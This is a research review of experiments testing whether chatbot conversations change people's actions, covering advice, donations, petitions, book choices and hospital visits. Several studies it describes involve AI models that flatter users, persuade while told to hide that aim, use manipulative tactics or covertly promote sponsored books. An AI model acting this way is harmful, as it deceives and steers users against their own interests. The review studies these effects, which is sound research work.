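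Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents have to book an appointment, that 45 days may be too short, and that they recruited fewer than the 431 people per group they had planned. The intention question also asked about the next 12 months, so a parent who answered 80 and had done nothing by day 45 still had more than ten months left. Longer access to a chatbot may also have more effect than three minutes with one. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) reports a trial in Chinese schools in which parents who could use a chatbot for two weeks were more likely to book or obtain the vaccine for their daughters than parents who were offered nothing.

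### Why there is no standard discount

The effect on behaviour, as a percentage of the effect on intention, varies between reviews, so a rule such as "halve the effect on intention to get the effect on behaviour" would be unreliable. The percentage is 55% in Webb and Sheeran's averages. Conner and Norman describe two other reviews of the same kind. In one, which covered 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, or 33%. In the other, which covered 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41, or 64%. The second percentage is almost twice the first, although the two reviews cover similar behaviour.

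The fraction of intentions that turn into actions depends on the action and on the study. In Webb and Sheeran's review, changed intentions had more effect on behaviour when people had more control over the behaviour, and when researchers followed them for less than about 12 weeks. A fraction calculated from gym visits may be wrong for an apology, which takes one phone call but depends on another person, or for a resignation, which may take months of saving.

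Researchers can't estimate an intervention's effect on behaviour by taking a percentage of its effect on intentions if it changes behaviour by some other means. The 15 experiments that barely changed intentions are one example. A chatbot that helps willing parents find a clinic could also raise vaccination rates without changing any answers to an intention question.

Intention results may still be good enough for choosing what to test next, as with the warning labels. Other researchers criticised a study by Sinclair and colleagues for measuring only people's intentions to act on climate change. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) accept that intentions are distinct from behaviour but argue that changing behaviour is not the only valid goal of such research. Webb and Sheeran's data give them some support, since interventions that changed intentions more also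 tended to change behaviour more (a correlation of 0.57). But effects on intentions explain only about a third of the variation in effects on behaviour, so ranking chatbots by their effect on intentions could easily put the wrong one first.

The uncertainty also makes follow-up studies hard to plan. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming AI lowered people's sense that they should make amends by about 0.26 compared with the critical one. Even if those ratings counted as intentions, the three reviews would imply an effect on actual apologies of between 0.09 and 0.17. A trial would need about 570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect, and about 2,100 per group for the smaller one.

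## What do people say they did when asked weeks later?

Intentions don't reliably predict actions, so some researchers wait a few weeks and then ask people what they did. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, three-quarters of the people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. But three-fifths of the control group, who had only talked with it about their hobbies, said the same.

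### How the UK trial worked

Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025 they recruited a sample that broadly matched the UK's adult population. Participants picked health, careers or relationships as a topic, then answered 16 questions that helped them choose a problem to discuss. One of the relationship questions was "Have you done things to hurt others that you might regret?", so Ruth could have brought up her quarrel.

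The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. Eight used versions of the same adviser, one for each combination of three optional features in its hidden instructions. These features were an emphasis on safe, evidence-based practice, a request for specific steps instead of general advice, and personalisation, which gave GPT-4o the participant's demographic details, survey scores and answers to the 16 questions. The eight advice conditions had 2,046 people in total. The other 256 people were in the control group, which talked about a hobby or interest with a version of GPT-4o whose only instruction was to keep to that subject. A second AI model screened the chatbot's messages for harmful advice before participants saw them.

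The researchers raised pay from at least £12 an hour to £18 for the follow-up two to three weeks later, and 2,190 people (95%) took part.

### What the 75% figure means

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice conditions and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference is 16.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 22. Luettgau and colleagues also describe it as a 27% increase (75.6 ÷ 59.5 = 1.27). Attrition can't explain the gap, because the difference would still be about 10 points if every missing person in the advice conditions had ignored the advice and every missing person in the control group had followed it.

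The control group's answers show that the 75% highlighted in the paper's summary can't be read as the share of people who did something because a chatbot told them to. The control group chatted about hobbies, but GPT-4o offers suggestions even when nobody has a problem to solve, and it gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange in those chats. Someone who talked about gardening may have been told that roses need mulch, and then mulched the roses. The control group's 59.5% is therefore the rate at which people say they follow an AI's advice on a light subject, not a measure of what they would do without an AI.

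The 16-point gap shows only that people were more likely to report following advice after a conversation about a personal problem than after one about a hobby. Part of the reason may be that advice was much denser in the personal conversations. If people acted on any given suggestion 16% of the time, whatever the subject, a person who heard five suggestions would have a 58% chance of acting on at least one, and a person who heard eight would have a 75% chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each suggestion as independent, but the results come close to both of the real figures without assuming that people take advice about their problems more seriously than advice about their hobbies. In this example, three-quarters of the people who heard eight suggestions could truthfully say they followed the advice while ignoring most of it.

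In the trial, people whose conversations contained more advice per message were more likely to report following it. The researchers did not directly vary the amount of advice, so they caution against treating it as the cause.

A harder problem is that researchers can't ask people who had no conversation with the chatbot whether they followed its advice. Someone who was already about to take up running can truthfully report that she followed GPT-4o's advice to run, even though the chatbot changed nothing. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need a control group that had discussed no problem and received no advice, and a question that both groups could answer, such as how often they exercised in the past two weeks.

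Participants who rated the advice as surprising right after the chat were somewhat more likely to report later that they had followed it. This is mild evidence against the idea that people only followed advice they would have taken anyway, because advice to do what someone already plans to do is rarely surprising.

### Who followed the advice, and on what

Personalisation was the only one of the three features that made a reliable difference. When GPT-4o had people's personal details, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, or about one extra person in every 24. Neither asking the chatbot for specific steps nor emphasising safe practice reliably increased the figure.

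The personalisation result is smaller than the 16-point gap but easier to interpret, because both groups discussed the same kinds of problem and received advice at about the same density. It is also less certain, because its interval runs from 0.2 to 8 points and it was the only clear effect among the three features and their combinations. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in commercial chatbots that remember many earlier conversations. However, a chatbot that knows more about people may also recommend things they are already inclined to do. More people would then report following the advice, but no more of them would have acted differently because of it.

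People who rated their problems as most severe were the least likely to report following the advice, though 62% still did. The rate was highest for problems of intermediate severity. The researchers also used GPT-4o to score the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Participants reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a safety concern because people do not seem to become more careful when more depends on the decision.

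But the severity of a person's problem correlated only weakly (0.18) with the stakes of the advice. A chatbot may tell someone whose marriage is ending to get more sleep or call a friend, which carries little risk. The 62% therefore doesn't mean that most people in a crisis made a major decision on an AI's advice. It is also close to the control group's 59.5%, although people with severe problems differ from the control group in too many ways for a fair comparison.

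People who discussed health were more likely to report following the advice (73.0%) than people who discussed relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers probably counted participants differently for this comparison. The rate may be higher for health than for careers because people can try a tip about sleep the same evening, while two or three weeks is often too short to find and apply for a new job.

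Of the ratings participants gave after the chat, their intention to follow the advice best predicted whether they later said they had. In the researchers' model, one more point on the intention scale roughly doubled the odds of saying so, which would raise a 75% chance to about 85%. This fits the wider research on intentions, but both answers came from the same person. People who tend to answer survey questions positively would score high on both, and people who remember their first answer may want the second to match.

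The same doubt applies to differences between groups. Religious participants, younger participants and frequent chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice. They may have followed it more often, or they may only have been more willing to say they had.

### Why well-being did not differ

The researchers combined participants' answers to questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into one well-being score, measured roughly in standard deviations. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Personalised advice led to slightly better well-being at follow-up than unpersonalised advice (by 0.05), but no better than the hobby chat.

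The trial was too small to show that the advice was useless or that people did not really follow it. In the advice conditions, people who said they had followed the advice gained about 0.11 more in well-being by the follow-up than people who said they had not. Even if following the advice caused all of that difference, the group's average would rise by only about 0.02 (0.16 × 0.11) if 16 more people in every hundred followed it, which is well within the interval.

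Following the advice probably did not cause all of the gain, because people in the control group who said they had followed the advice about their hobby gained at least as much (0.17). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that motivated people may both take advice and feel better for other reasons, or that some people may report both because they think the researchers expect it. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the results can't show whether either kind of conversation was better for people than no conversation.

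### How self-reports go wrong

The most obvious weakness of asking people weeks later is that they misremember. Three weeks after the chat, Ruth may remember that someone told her to apologise but not whether it was the chatbot or her aunt. She may also forget small things she did, such as softening a text message. Waiting longer makes these errors worse, but asking sooner gives people less time to act.

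Ruth may also want to look consistent. If she told the researchers in July that she intended to apologise, saying in August that she hasn't means admitting she didn't follow through. Memory errors can go in either direction, but wanting to look consistent mostly leads people to say they followed the advice when they didn't, because few people in such a trial will have said they intended to ignore it. Wanting to look sensible or considerate has the same effect when the advice was to drink less or call one's mother.

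Asking whether someone followed the advice can be too vague. A 20-minute conversation may contain a dozen suggestions, but the researchers analysed whether people followed the advice as a yes or no. Someone who tried one suggestion for a day and someone who reorganised their life could both truthfully say yes. A question is more precise if it names a single action and a period, as in "Since 10 July, have you told your sister that you are sorry?" Researchers with access to the transcripts can tailor such questions to each person. GPT-4o had already picked out the most important piece of advice in each conversation to score the stakes, and a follow-up survey could quote that advice.

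Finally, a survey can change what people do. Ruth may have no particular plan when she closes the chat. Researchers then ask her in a survey how likely she is to follow the advice. She decides that she probably will, and later remembers having said so. Psychologists use the term *question–behaviour effect* when asking people about an action makes them more likely to take it. Ruth's later report that she apologised is accurate, but the survey partly caused an apology that is attributed to the chatbot. Knowing that another survey is coming could have a similar effect.

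### Which errors cancel between groups

Random assignment makes it likely that the groups start out equally likely to misremember and equally eager to please. Some of the errors therefore largely disappear when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's, though people's memories are no more accurate.

The table shows how this works for an imaginary trial in which 24% of the control group and 30% of the chatbot group really apologise. In the second row, 5% of the people who apologised have forgotten by the follow-up, and 10% of those who did not apologise say they did. In the last two rows, the rate of false claims rises to 20% in the chatbot group only.

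| | Control group says it apologised | Chatbot group says it apologised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports accurately | 24.0% | 30.0% | 6.0 points |
| Both groups make the same errors | 30.4% | 35.5% | 5.1 points |
| Chatbot group makes more false claims | 30.4% | 42.5% | 12.1 points |
| Chatbot group makes more false claims, and the chatbot has no real effect | 30.4% | 38.0% | 7.6 points |

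When both groups misreport at the same rates, each group's percentage is wrong but the difference between them is nearly right. The chatbot looks slightly less effective than it is, because false claims come from people who did not apologise, and the control group has more of them. The reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates (6 × 0.85 = 5.1). Unequal error rates can make a real effect look twice as large or show an effect where there is none. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

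In the UK trial, memory errors are the most likely to cancel when the two groups are compared, since both waited equally long. The effect of asking about intentions should also mostly cancel, because the control group answered that question too. It would not cancel completely if the question had more effect on people who had just discussed a problem, for example by turning a vague wish into a plan. The 75.6% figure still includes the full effect, because it describes people who had answered questions about the advice minutes after receiving it, which ordinary users are not asked to do. Researchers could measure the effect by asking a random half of the participants about their intentions and comparing what the two halves later do.

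The wish to look good is less likely to affect the groups equally. Few people mind admitting that they never tried a new recipe, but someone who told a chatbot that they drink too much may find it harder to admit that nothing has changed. That reluctance would raise the reported rate more in the advice conditions than in the control group, which would exaggerate the 16-point gap. But if half of each group had really followed the advice, false claims could explain the whole gap only if the other half made them about 32 percentage points more often in the advice conditions than in the control group. That is a large difference, so false claims probably explain only some of the gap.

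Embarrassment is less likely to distort the comparison between personalised and unpersonalised advice, because people in both groups had similar problems to be embarrassed about. But the groups differed by only 4 points, so a small imbalance in reporting would be enough to produce the difference.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

People use AI products every week, so a single chat is a weak test of their effects. In early 2026, researchers in the US ran the three-week trial that compared affirming, neutral and challenging AIs with no AI. The 1,364 participants matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Those with an AI had 12 conversations, four a week, on subjects they picked from a list of 16. The researchers chose situations where agreement from the AI could do real harm because the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending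 a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

People who had talked with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who had talked with the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.26). But they did not report spending less time with other people (*d* = −0.05, which could easily be chance). The researchers conclude that the affirming AI changed how people saw their social lives but not how they behaved.

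That conclusion is reasonable but somewhat too firm. If the four groups were about equal in size, the result for social time is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.20 to a rise of about 0.10, and a fall of 0.20 would be almost as large as the effect on satisfaction. The measure is also broad. Ruth would give the same answer about social time if she spent as many hours with her family as before but stopped raising anything difficult with her sister. The researchers planned the satisfaction measure before the study but classed it as exploratory, so that result needs repeating as well.

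The researchers' explanation for the lower satisfaction is that participants compared the people in their lives with the AI. Participants with the neutral AI felt that the people in their lives understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points. With the affirming AI, the gap was 0.13 points. In a statistical model, this smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers' single-conversation test found no sign that the affirming AI made users blame other people more.

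The measure closest to Ruth's case is whether people acted on the advice. The surveys asked participants what they had done because of it, but the researchers treated this as a secondary measure and do not report the answers in the main text of their paper. They do report that, after their sessions, people with the affirming AI had stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the other AIs. The affirming AI's suggestions were also more focused on the user and less considerate of others, so even if people had followed every AI's advice equally, their treatment of friends and relatives would have differed. The published findings do not show whether anyone was treated worse as a result.

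The question–behaviour effect cancels better in some of the trial's comparisons than in others. People in the three AI groups answered questions after every session and every week, but people without an AI answered only at the start and the end. Comparing the affirming and neutral AIs is therefore fair in this respect, but comparing an AI with no AI measures the combined effect of 12 conversations and many surveys, some of which asked people to think about their relationships and plans.

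### Four weeks of daily ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that directly tested whether chatbots replace human company. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured socialising with a questionnaire about contact with family, friends and others, scored from 0 to 5.

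By the end, participants reported socialising slightly less than at the start, by about 0.02 on that scale, and feeling slightly less lonely. Both changes are weak evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that a holiday or a change of season could have had the same effect.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day also reported socialising less at the end of the study, after the researchers adjusted for how much they socialised at the start. Participants averaged just over 5 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. The researchers did not assign people to heavier or lighter use, so something else could have caused both the heavier use and the reduced socialising. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT for longer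 because their evenings are free. Adjusting for the first week's answers would not account for a change like this.

The random assignment provides better evidence, and it showed little effect on socialising. In the clearest average difference, people with the expressive voice socialised slightly more than people who used text, by 0.03, which could be chance (p = 0.09). Some differences appeared among heavy users. For example, those with the neutral voice socialised less than those using text, but this again depends on who chose to talk for longer. The trial gives no firm evidence that a month of short daily chats changed how much people socialised.

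### Choosing between an AI and a person

Participants in the same trial were asked at the start and again after 28 days whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the share who chose a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who chose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The shares add up to more than 100% because people could choose both.

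As with the fall in socialising, other things that happened that month could have caused these overall changes. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it for comparison, but researchers can compare people by the topics they were assigned.

| Assigned topics | Would choose a chatbot, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
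| Participant's own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology. Relative to the change in that group, people who discussed personal topics had a 12.8-point rise in preference for the chatbot and an 8.8-point fall in preference for a person. Something about the personal conversations, not just a month of using ChatGPT, seems to have changed people's preferences.

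The first column, however, shows that the groups differed before the conversations could have had any effect. In the personal group, 31.6% already chose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, random assignment would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 400. The likelier cause is the loss of participants. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, after excluding 644 for missing daily tasks and 535 for missing the first or last survey, among others. People who disliked telling ChatGPT about their lives may have skipped their tasks when those tasks were personal, but stayed when the subject was history. Shi and colleagues corrected for the unequal start by adjusting for people's initial preferences. But the people who stayed in the personal group may also have been the most likely to warm to a chatbot, which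 the adjustment doesn't correct for, so some of the 12.8 points may come from that.

Two other experiments in the same paper avoid much of this problem because they were short. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a stranger, regardless of which they had asked for. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again even if they had originally wanted a human. But a stranger in an online study is a poor substitute for a friend, and participants answered within minutes of the conversation.

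All these choices are stated intentions, even those from the end of the four-week trial. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the new preferences changed whom people turned to for support. As a partial check, the same 981 people reported almost no change in how much they socialised on the trial's other questionnaire. This is compatible with the change in preferences, because people may have seen their friends as often as before but confided in them less, or said they would confide in a chatbot but still phoned a friend when they needed support. To find out which happened, the researchers would have had to ask participants whom they had confided in during the month, or obtain a record of it.

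## Does an action taken right after the conversation tell us about later behaviour?

A conversation with an AI can lead many more people to sign a petition or give money to charity right afterwards. But when researchers offered people a second chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of the conversation.

Both findings come from experiments that offer participants a real choice as soon as the chat ends, so they don't depend on participants' memories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used donations. Five of the same researchers had published two experiments with petitions earlier, in April 2026.

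### Signing a real petition

The petition experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight petitions from real organisations, such as the Woodland Trust's petition to protect trees. Participants rated their support for the petition, had a typed conversation with an AI model, and then rated their support again. For about four in five participants, the model had hidden instructions to persuade them to sign and not to reveal that aim. The rest, the control group, talked with an AI about an unrelated subject such as recycling.

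A petition form then opened inside the survey. Anyone who wanted to sign entered a name and email address, which went to the petition's website without the researchers storing them. Signing is therefore an observed behaviour with a small downside, since it puts a person's name to a cause and may bring campaign emails.

Talking with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (about one extra signature for every eight people) and 19.7 in the second (about one for every five). The control group saw the same form, so being asked to sign does not alone explain these increases. But part of the effect may come from spending several minutes thinking about the petition, which the control group did not do. The increase may have been larger in the second experiment because the AI used strategies designed to prompt action, but some of the models and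 petitions had also changed.

In the first experiment, participants could also give the organisation part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, or earn money for it by clicking repeatedly, at 3p a click. The clicking task measures how much tedious work people will do for a cause, so it is harder to dismiss as a polite gesture than a single signature is.

### Why changed opinions did not predict signatures

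The same researchers tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. For each version, they estimated how much it raised support for the petition and signing, compared with the control group. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, which is close to no relationship.

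This correlation compares versions of the AI, not people. Someone who strongly supports a petition may still be far more likely to sign it than someone who opposes it. The correlation helps researchers judge whether the chatbot that is best at changing opinions is also the best at getting people to act.

However, although thousands of people took part, the first correlation was calculated from only 15 data points and the second from eight. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Webb and Sheeran's review found a correlation of 0.57 between effects on intentions and effects on behaviour. The second interval includes that value and the first ends just below it, so although the experiments found no evidence of a relationship, they did not rule one out.

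Chance differences between the groups also pull such a correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, each of the eight versions used a different strategy with about 1,000 people. Even if all eight had been equally effective, the best and worst signing rates would typically have differed by about 4 points. The actual difference was 7.5 points, so a good part of it could be due to chance.

The effect sizes are stronger evidence than the correlation. The eight strategies raised support for the petition by between 0.02 and 0.25 standard deviations, and some had no detectable effect on support, but all eight raised signing by at least 16 points. An AI can therefore get people to sign while barely changing their opinions.

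*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% better at changing political opinions than simply telling it to be persuasive. The petition experiments confirmed that information-heavy conversations changed opinions more, but these conversations produced no more signatures than the others.

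One explanation is that the AI changed some people's opinions and other people's actions. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who had. A check by the researchers suggested that this pattern did not arise because strong supporters had little room to move up the seven-point opinion scale. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits what psychologists know about inclined abstainers, who favour an action but have not taken it. They can act without changing their minds, so an experiment that measures only opinions could miss the AI's effect on them.

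Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also found that opinions and actions did not always change together. In experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, researchers compared Gemini 3 Pro with a set of information cards. On public policy, the AI strengthened more people's opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but it did not detectably increase donations. On health, a version told to use manipulative tactics changed more people's preferences between two food supplements, but neither that version nor a milder one made people detectably more willing to give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement.

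Some of these differences may be chance, since an effect can be detectable on one measure and fall just short on another. The researchers had also invented the supplements and the organisations behind the petitions, and told participants so only at the end. Participants made what they believed were real choices, but no petition gained a signature. Inventing the organisations lets researchers test a manipulative AI without helping or harming a real cause, but it can leave doubt about whether participants believed they were real.

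### An AI against professional fundraisers

A donation is a finer measure than a signature because people can choose how much to give. In their donation experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The firm had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told the AI to focus on what donations achieve, because an earlier experiment had suggested this approach gets people to act.

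The 2,888 participants typed messages to the AI, to a canvasser or, in the control group, to an AI that discussed a non-political subject. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about ten minutes. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. In September 2026, the researchers invited participants back, gave them a new £1 bonus and asked them to choose again.

The table shows the differences in average donations. One percentage point of the bonus is one penny, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

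| Comparison | Right after the conversation | About 4.5 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI against control group | +21.3 points (16.6 to 26.0) | No detectable effect |
| Canvassers against control group | +6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6) | No detectable effect |
| AI against canvassers | +14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1) | +1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0) |

The AI's immediate effect was about three times as large as the canvassers'. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The result applies to typed conversations, in which canvassers can't use their voice or facial expressions.

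The AI's advantage over the canvassers had clearly shrunk by the follow-up. Even the top of the later interval, 5 points, is only about a third of the original 14.7 points. It is less certain that the AI's effect compared with no persuasion had disappeared, because the control group started with only 341 people, which makes any comparison with it imprecise. If that comparison lost as little precision over time as the one between the AI and the canvassers, a lasting effect of 5 pence would have had about a 50% chance of going undetected.

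The effect on opinions faded too, but the researchers could still detect a small effect at the follow-up. In their three experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points a median of ten months later, about 14% of its original size. If the effect on donations had shrunk by the same proportion, the AI would still have been raising donations by about 3 pence at the follow-up, and the researchers would probably have failed to detect the difference. The results therefore don't show that effects on actions fade faster than effects on opinions.

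The follow-up, which was not preregistered, also measured only whether the first conversation affected a second decision of the same kind, with a new bonus and another direct request. It could not show whether anyone had given to Save the Children unprompted in the meantime. Some people may also have given less the second time because they felt they had already done their part, which would hide a lasting increase in their sympathy for the charity.

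How much the fading matters depends on the action. Save the Children keeps the money from the first decision even if the conversation has no effect on the next one. A single apology can likewise end a quarrel, so Ruth doesn't need to stay persuaded for five months. But a chatbot meant to help someone exercise or take a medicine every day has to affect many later decisions, and the donation result gives us reason not to assume that one conversation will.

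### What a cheap, immediate action leaves out

An on-the-spot choice removes most of the reasons people fail to act on their intentions, such as forgetting or being too busy. The method is therefore good for testing whether a conversation can move someone to act at all, but a poor predictor of actions that people have to start by themselves days later.

The actions also take little effort or money. The petition researchers acknowledge this and say future studies should test whether the effects extend to more consequential behaviour, such as vaccination or a change of diet. People may also feel differently about giving away a bonus they have just received than about giving the same amount from their wages.

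The effect of a conversation can depend heavily on what the choice costs. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine placed these books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot actively promoted them, 61.2% did.

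Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no detectable difference between the groups. The chatbot had a large effect on which free book people picked, but no clear effect on whether they preferred it to the dollar. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that people were as committed to the promoted books as others were to books they had chosen more freely. Recording only the first choice would not have shown whether the chatbot made anyone more willing to pay.

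The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or about one in seven of those who had first kept it. Most people stood by their decision after learning about the promotion, though they had only minutes to reconsider. Keeping a book also doesn't show that someone will read it, and people who had used a chatbot rated themselves no more likely to read their book in the next month than people who had used the search engine.

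Payment also keeps people in the conversation, and the petition researchers note that such engagement may be hard to achieve outside a paid survey. If only one in 20 people would talk to a charity's chatbot for ten minutes unpaid, and it affected them as much as it affected participants in the donation experiment, the chatbot would raise about 1 penny per person approached instead of 21. The people who agreed to talk might also differ from paid participants, perhaps because they already liked the charity.

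The effect measured right after a conversation can be larger than the later effect, since most obstacles to acting appear only after the chat. It can also be smaller, because some people need time to decide. For example, a parent may want to talk to a partner before agreeing to a vaccination, and would count as unmoved in an experiment that ended with the conversation.

### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

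Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing a charity and is then asked to donate to it can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. If the donation is real, acting on that guess costs participants money, but this does not rule out a demand effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues reply that if participants were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, the effects would be unlikely to last for months. That is a reasonable defence of their results on political opinions, where a small effect, a seventh of the original, remained after five to ten months. The part that lasted was probably genuine, but some of the rest could still have come from a wish to please. The defence does not apply to the donations, because the researchers detected no lasting effect on those.

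The comparison with the canvassers supports the donation result better. People who talked to canvassers were in the same kind of study, faced the same request and could also guess its purpose, yet they gave much less than people who talked to the AI. A general wish to please the researchers would have raised donations in both groups, so it can't easily explain the 14.7-point gap between them. It could explain part of that gap if the AI made the study's purpose more obvious than the canvassers did. It could also explain part of the 21.3-point difference between the AI group and the control group, whose conversation had nothing to do with the charity.

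In the book experiments, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any promotion. In the group where 61.2% chose a sponsored book, only 22.3% reported noticing any bias, so most people who chose a sponsored book can't have done so because they had worked out what the researchers were testing. That explanation is more plausible for the petition experiments, because the AI spent the conversation discussing the same petition that then appeared on the screen.

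## How can a conversation be linked to records of what a person did?

When a public hospital in China offered patients a chatbot before their appointments, its doctors prescribed medicine at fewer visits and ordered tests at more of them. Chen and colleagues found this in the hospital's own records, which cover every patient who came. These patients were going to see a doctor anyway, whereas the people in the petition and donation experiments made their decisions inside a survey.

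Large trials of similar tools often collect only survey answers. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Participants who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit were more likely to say they felt prepared than those who used a basic chatbot. Both groups answered right after the chat, so their answers can't show what happened at the visit.

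### From the chat to the hospital file

Researchers do most of the work of linking a chat to a record before the chat takes place. They need permission to use the records, from the participants or from an ethics board, and an identifier, such as a patient number, that appears in both their own data and the record. J-PAL's *Using administrative data for randomized evaluations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, recommends obtaining the identifier before assigning anyone to a group. If researchers ask for it later, people who have used a helpful chatbot for a month may be more willing to give their patient number than people who got nothing, and the researchers would then find more records for the chatbot group.

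Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because patients booked through the hospital's online system, which already identified them. The trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025. The researchers randomly chose 117 of 179 doctors whose patients might get the chatbot; the other 62 doctors' patients never did. Each time someone booked with one of the 117, they were randomly assigned to receive a link to the chatbot or not. The link arrived on average about a day before the visit.

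The chatbot logged the time and content of every message, and each link to it expired after the appointment. Patients were offered the chatbot before 5,828 visits and used it before 998 of them (17.1%). The researchers matched the logs to the hospital's files by patient identifier, but failed to match the conversations for 42 of the 998 visits, which left a small gap in their analysis of what the chatbot wrote. The gap did not affect the comparison of prescriptions, because that depends only on the visit's group and what the doctor recorded.

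Researchers should also preregister the outcomes and the period they cover, because a hospital file contains hundreds of things to count. The public registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), listed prescriptions and the use of diagnostic tools among the main outcomes. It also included follow-up visits, but didn't specify how soon a visit had to follow to count. The results for prescriptions and tests therefore deserve more trust than the result for return visits, which depends on a two-week window that isn't in the registration. The registration also listed visit length and hospital admissions, but the July 2026 paper gives no results for either. The registered plan was to offer the chatbot for two weeks, but the trial lasted a month.

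Finally, the researchers compare everyone who was offered the chatbot, including people who ignored it, with everyone who was not. The difference in outcomes is the *intention-to-treat effect*. Comparing users with non-users would lose the benefit of random assignment, because users in this trial were younger and more often male, employed and on their first visit of the period. First visits ended in a prescription 81% of the time, compared with 87% for all visits, so users would probably have received fewer prescriptions even without a chatbot.

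Chen and colleagues left out 832 of the 12,498 bookings with the 117 doctors because the patient never came and so had no file for that day. Excluding them could have distorted the results if the chatbot had persuaded people to stay at home, but patients in both groups kept their appointments at almost the same rate. Counting the missed appointments as visits without a prescription would reduce the main effect from 4.6 to about 4.3 percentage points.

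### Where the link can break

Often the only identifiers that a chat log and an outside record share are a name, an address and a date of birth. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* lists typing errors and changed surnames or addresses among the reasons why matching fails. Sometimes a person's chat is linked to a stranger's record. According to *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, such false matches usually pull the estimated effect towards zero.

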